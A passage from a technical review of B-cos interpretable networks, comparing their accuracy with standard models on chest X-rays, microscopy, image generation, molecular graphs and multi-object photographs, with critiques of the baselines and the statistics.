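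The missing conversions matter because CLIP's ResNet-50 is weak by later standards, with a zero-shot accuracy of 60% on ImageNet. Zhai and colleagues reached 73.4% in 2023 with a medium-sized vision transformer trained from scratch, and 84.5% with a much larger pretrained image encoder. Even a lossless conversion of the ResNet-50 would score 13 to 24 percentage points below these models. Arya and colleagues' classifier experiments suggest that converting a transformer encoder is feasible, but a stronger encoder may also lose more accuracy, since the ResNet-50 classifier with the best starting weights lost the most.

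*FaCT* (2025) adds sparse autoencoders to an image classifier with B-cos layers. The autoencoders break a layer's features into a larger set of more specific concepts. They have no biases, which makes it possible to trace each concept back to the pixels and forward to the class score. Such autoencoders might also suit a converted CLIP encoder, because its embeddings mix many concepts.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* uses B-cos layers in a model that generates images from a text prompt. Its explanation maps link regions of the generated image to individual words, which can reveal that the model has ignored part of the prompt. The images are worse than those of standard models. *B-cos LM* converts language models, which suggests that CLIP's text encoder could also be converted. CLIP's similarity score could then be explained in terms of both the image and the text.

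*DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts DINO for interpretable image classification using a method other than B-cos, and cites B-cos networks among earlier work. For someone who needs B-cos explanations from a current vision-language encoder, the only option for now is to run the conversion and test the converted model on their own kind of image.

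## Accuracy of B-cos models on medical images, graphs and other tasks

Outside ImageNet, the effect of B-cos layers on accuracy varies widely. B-cos networks beat their standard counterparts in some tests on chest X-rays and handwritten digits, but they lose six to eight points on molecules and up to eight on blood cells. Losses of several points are more common than on ImageNet, where a convolutional network usually loses about one. However, some of the largest differences come from comparisons in which the networks were trained differently or the runs were not repeated.

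### Chest X-rays

In their July 2025 study, Arya and colleagues tested B-cos networks on two chest X-ray datasets. The task on RSNA is to classify whether an image shows pneumonia, and the task on VinBig is to detect 14 findings, several of which can appear in the same image.

The standard networks and the converted B-cos ones started from the same ImageNet weights and trained for 30 epochs. Two of the B-cos versions also used BlurPool or ASAP to remove grid patterns from the explanations. Each score is an average over 15 runs.

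For VinBig, the main score is mean average precision (mAP). For each finding, all images are ranked by the network's score, and average precision is higher when the images that have the finding are nearer the top. mAP is the mean over all findings. "Oversampling" means showing images from rare classes more often during training. An asterisk marks the settings that Arya and colleagues chose for their main results.

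| Network, dataset and training | Score | Standard | B-cos | B-cos with BlurPool | B-cos with ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, RSNA, heavy augmentation, oversampling* | Accuracy | 83.5% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| The same* | AUROC | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-50, RSNA, heavy augmentation | Accuracy | 83.4% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-50, RSNA, no augmentation | Accuracy | 83.4% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 82.2% |
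| ResNet-50, VinBig, light augmentation* | mAP | 50.6% | 53.5% | 47.8% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50, VinBig, heavy augmentation | mAP | 50.7% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-50, VinBig, no augmentation | mAP | 50.7% | 46.3% | 43.7% | 43.3% |
| DenseNet-121, VinBig, heavy augmentation | mAP | 52.1% | 49.0% | 47.5% | 47.7% |

In the main RSNA setting, the B-cos network is 3.0 pp less accurate than the standard one, but accuracy is a poor measure here. The reported scores imply that about 225 of every 1,000 images show pneumonia, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Out of 1,000 images, the standard network finds roughly 114 of the 225 cases and raises 54 false alarms, while the B-cos network finds 168 and raises 138. The B-cos network therefore makes more mistakes in total but misses about half as many cases.

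Much of this difference comes from where the decision threshold falls. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 3.4 pp higher for the B-cos network. Without oversampling, the B-cos network is also slightly more accurate than the standard one. A ConvNeXt-Base shows the same pattern on RSNA. Its B-cos version is 1.6 pp less accurate than the standard version but finds 80% of pneumonia cases, compared with 45%. Comparisons between such models are fairer when both thresholds are first set on held-out images, for example to give the same number of false alarms.

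The gains are also open to doubt because the standard ResNet-50 may have been trained without the augmentation. Without oversampling, its accuracy on RSNA is reported as 83.4% with no, light and heavy augmentation, and its mAP on VinBig stays between 50.6% and 50.7%. Augmentation rarely changes a network's results so little, and the B-cos network's mAP ranges from 46.3% to 53.5% over the same three settings.

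If so, only the rows without augmentation are fair comparisons. In those rows, the B-cos network's accuracy on RSNA is 0.4 pp lower. On VinBig, its mAP is 4.4 points lower, but its AUROC is 4.1 pp higher.

### Where the grid artefacts come from

The grid patterns come from aliasing. When a network keeps only every second value of its feature maps, any pattern that repeats more often than once every four pixels shows up as a false, coarser pattern.

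A wave that repeats every three pixels might have the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 and so on. Keeping every second value gives the same sequence, 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, but the values are now two pixels apart, so the wave appears to repeat every six pixels. This false wave changes the cosine factor, which makes W(x) stronger and weaker at regular intervals. A ResNet-50 shrinks its feature maps several times, so grids with different spacings can overlap.

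Uneven coverage probably adds to the pattern. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If all its weights are equal, the pixels it covers twice get twice the weight in W(x), even on a plain grey image.

BlurPool can even this out. For example, the filter can move one pixel at a time, with a blur weighted 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 combining neighbouring outputs before every second one is dropped. An output at a kept position then contributes 1/2 to its own sample, and an output at a dropped position contributes 1/4 to each of its two neighbours, so both have a total weight of 1/2. ASAP instead works on frequencies, and tapers its cut-off to avoid ripples at edges.

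### Whether removing the grid costs accuracy

On VinBig, removing the grid clearly lowers accuracy. Both repaired versions score below the plain B-cos network in every row of the table, by 1.3 to 5.9 points of mAP. The largest drop is in the main ResNet-50 setting, where the B-cos network beats the standard network by 2.9 points without the repair but trails it by about 3 with the repair. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the repair preserves performance.

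On RSNA, the accuracy loss ranges from 0 to 1.5 pp. Arya and colleagues found no significant loss, but accuracy with BlurPool in the main setting drops by an average of 1.3 pp over 15 matched runs, and individual runs vary by less than 1 pp. That drop would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary paired t-test, so they may have used a stricter test.

The repair might lower accuracy more on VinBig because some findings, such as calcifications, can be small, and blurring removes fine detail. Another possible reason is that the pretrained weights were trained with ordinary downsampling, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the repair also lowered ImageNet accuracy in networks that started from random weights.

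On VinBig, ASAP mainly reduced the share of cases that the ConvNeXt models found, from 47.6% to 33.4% in the Tiny model and from 44.8% to 31.5% in the Base model. AUROC changed by less than 1 pp. As on RSNA, a different threshold might recover most of the missed cases.

The repaired explanations are smoother, but they don't always have more of their positive evidence inside the marked disease regions. The overlap score that doubled for the ResNet-50 on RSNA counts only pixels whose values are at least half the map's full range. A map with a few sharp spikes has very few such pixels, so removing the spikes raises the score even if the evidence stays where it was. The share of the ResNet-50's positive evidence inside the disease regions fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP. For the ConvNeXt-Base on the same dataset, the share rose from 18.6% to 20.1% with BlurPool and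 21.9% with ASAP.

A simpler option is to leave the network unchanged and smooth its contribution maps. This doesn't affect any predictions, but the false patterns would remain in the network's computation.

### Tissue and blood cells

In *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024) compared small B-cos transformers with standard ones on microscope images. They trained both kinds from scratch on patches of colorectal tissue and on single white blood cells. For a third dataset, of colorectal cancer slides, they fine-tuned the models trained on the tissue patches.

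They also tested the Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. The results below are for the ordinary softmax loss. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Here it seems to weight rare and common classes equally.

| Images | Model | Standard accuracy | B-cos accuracy | Difference | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
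| Tissue | ViT-Tiny | 92.7% | 91.1% | −1.6 pp | −2.1 |
| Tissue | ViT-Small | 91.1% | 90.1% | −1.0 pp | −0.8 |
| Blood cells | ViT-Tiny | 90.1% | 87.1% | −3.0 pp | −3.3 |
| Blood cells | ViT-Small | 93.1% | 89.8% | −3.3 pp | −3.4 |
| Cancer slides | ViT-Tiny | 78.8% | 77.4% | −1.4 pp | +3.9 |
| Cancer slides | ViT-Small | 78.6% | 76.3% | −2.3 pp | +3.9 |
| Tissue | Swin-Tiny | 92.1% | 93.5% | +1.4 pp | +2.4 |
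| Blood cells | Swin-Tiny | 94.1% | 93.9% | −0.2 pp | +4.8 |

These losses are much smaller than the 5 to 10 pp that plain Tiny and Small transformers lost on ImageNet, probably partly because the tasks have far fewer classes. The models also divide images into patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16, so each unit in the first layer compares its weights with 384 values instead of 1,536. This may help if, as suggested earlier, large, varied patches are hard for B-cos units to match. But Tran and colleagues also used MaxOut, which adds weights, so the patch size may not be the cause.

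The researchers attribute the higher F1 on the cancer slides to pretraining. They think a pretrained B-cos model's weights are already aligned, so training can focus on classification. But accuracy fell for both models in the table, so the B-cos versions probably did better on rare tissue types and worse on common ones.

The choice of loss function mattered more for the blood cells. With binary cross-entropy, the usual choice for B-cos networks, the accuracy gap grew to 6.5 pp for the Tiny model and 7.8 pp for the Small one, while the accuracy of the standard models barely changed. The tables give one figure per model and no spread between runs, so differences of 1 or 2 pp could be chance. The accuracy drops on blood cells are more convincing because they appear in all four pairs of plain transformers.

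### Image generation

Researchers judge image generators by image quality rather than accuracy. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (July 2025), researchers at ETH Zürich measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They acknowledge that B-cos layers currently reduce image quality.

One study used B-cos layers to rebuild the part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that turns noise into an image, and trained an ordinary version with the same settings. The rebuilt part apparently started from random weights, while the text encoder kept its pretrained weights. The training data was 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins, at only 64 by 64 pixels. Each model trained for one million steps with three images per step, so it saw every picture about 30 times. This experiment is very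 small for image generation and doesn't show how B-cos layers would affect a full-sized model.

Part of the loss in image quality comes from design choices that make the explanations useful. Diffusion models usually predict the noise in an image. The B-cos version that predicted noise produced better images than the versions that predicted the clean image, but its explanations were much less useful.

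In the six-channel encoding, a colour and its complement should add up to 1, so the researchers can check how much of the picture W(x) reproduces. Noise averages to zero, so the two channels of each pair roughly cancel and the check fails. The version with the clearest explanations also received simpler text features, which represent each word fragment on its own, instead of the full output of the text encoder. Comparing that version with ordinary Stable Diffusion therefore measures the effect of the simpler text features as well as the effect of B-cos layers.

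### Graphs and molecules

Graph networks process objects and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer of a graph isomorphism network (GIN), every node adds its neighbours' features to its own and passes the sum through a small neural network. In *B-cos GNNs* (May 2026), researchers at Saarland University replaced these small networks with B-cos layers. Addition is linear, so the nodes' contributions still sum to the output.

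They trained standard and B-cos versions with the same depth and width on six datasets, with five random seeds each. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Task | Standard GIN | B-cos GIN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | Find which of two shapes a graph contains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | Identify the halogens in a molecule and their positions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
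| MNIST-75sp | Recognise digits drawn as linked image regions | 0.86 | 0.93 | +0.07 |
| PATTERN | Find nodes that belong to a hidden pattern | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| NCI1 | Predict activity against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| MolHIV | Predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.06 |

The first two datasets are too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy, because both networks get everything right. The gain on digits is less certain, because a second table in the same work lists the standard GIN at 0.89 to 0.90 on that dataset, which would reduce the gain to 0.03 or 0.04. The losses on NCI1 and MolHIV are probably real, because they are larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.03.

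B-cos explanations matched the known correct explanations better than those of three competing methods on BA-2Motif, Di-Halo-Benzene and MNIST-75sp, where the B-cos network loses no accuracy. NCI1 and MolHIV, the real-molecule datasets where the network scores lower, have no verified explanations to compare with, so B-cos explanations may not be as good there.

These B-cos GINs have no activation functions, which may cause part of the loss. At B=1, the small networks inside them are therefore purely linear. On NCI1, raising B from 1 to 2 increased the validation F1 from 0.58 to 0.70, while higher values lowered it slightly. The CIFAR-10 network used MaxOut and was already accurate at B=1. Adding MaxOut, or keeping ReLU as converted image classifiers do, might help close the gap on molecules. *B-cos GNNs* also cites *B-cos LM* for a similar trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in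 language models.

### Photographs with several objects

The PASCAL VOC and MS COCO datasets contain everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned standard and B-cos ResNet-50s on both, starting from ImageNet weights. They wanted to train networks to look at the right objects, so they combined two goals in one loss:

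L = L_class + λ · L_loc

The first term of the loss rewards correct labels. In the version the researchers favour, the second term, L_loc, rewards a high share of positive evidence inside boxes drawn around the objects, and λ sets its weight. If 30% of the positive evidence for "bicycle" lies inside the bicycle's box, L_loc is −0.3, and moving more of the evidence into the box lowers the loss.

Rao and colleagues saved models throughout training and kept every one that no other model beat on both classification and localisation. This makes it hard to give a single figure for the accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. A B-cos network with a high F1 may have poor localisation, and one with good localisation may have a lower F1 as a result. A fair estimate would compare standard and B-cos models trained with λ = 0, so that neither loses classification accuracy to better localisation.

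### Classifying by comparison with training images

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that explains a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. A B-cos network first turns the image into a list of features. *COMiX* then finds the most similar training image, takes its class as a first guess and selects the features that best identify that class. For each selected feature, it looks up the training images with the closest values, and it decides the final answer by a vote over their labels.

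This method can lose accuracy twice, once by using a B-cos network and again by voting on a few features. Sivaprasad and colleagues measured both steps with vision transformers, which they trained on ImageNet and then on each target dataset:

| Dataset | Standard ViT | B-cos ViT | *COMiX* | Cost of B-cos layers | Further change with *COMiX* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | 90.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% | −1.0 pp | −1.6 pp |
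| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 79.6% | 79.2% | 74.1% | −0.4 pp | −5.1 pp |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 90.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% | −4.2 pp | +0.3 pp |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% | −0.2 pp | −1.9 pp |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 76.4% | −2.5 pp | +0.3 pp |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 77.8% | 74.3% | −1.1 pp | −3.5 pp |

This is the most direct test of whether the accuracy loss is larger on datasets other than ImageNet, because the same researchers compared the same kinds of network on all six datasets. Compared with ImageNet, the B-cos layers reduced accuracy more on car models and CIFAR-100, about the same on cats and dogs, and less on birds and CIFAR-10. The 0.2 pp loss on CIFAR-10 is close to the B-cos model's listed spread of 0.15 pp, so it is too small to distinguish from no loss.

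The bird results also show how much the baseline matters. B-cos ResNets and DenseNets scored 1.7 to 4.6 pp below standard ones on the same dataset. But Sivaprasad and colleagues took the standard accuracies from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for much of the gap. Their own transformer comparison, which found a loss of 0.4 pp, is better evidence.

The loss on car models is the largest, and it may be larger still, because another table in the paper lists the standard ViT's accuracy as 92.7% instead of 90.7%. Some of the loss seems to come from the B-cos network's final classifier. When Sivaprasad and colleagues replaced that classifier with a vote over the three most similar training images, compared using all the features, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.0%. The features therefore contain information about car models that the classifier doesn't use, so retraining only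 that last layer would be an easy first step for someone who sees a similar loss.
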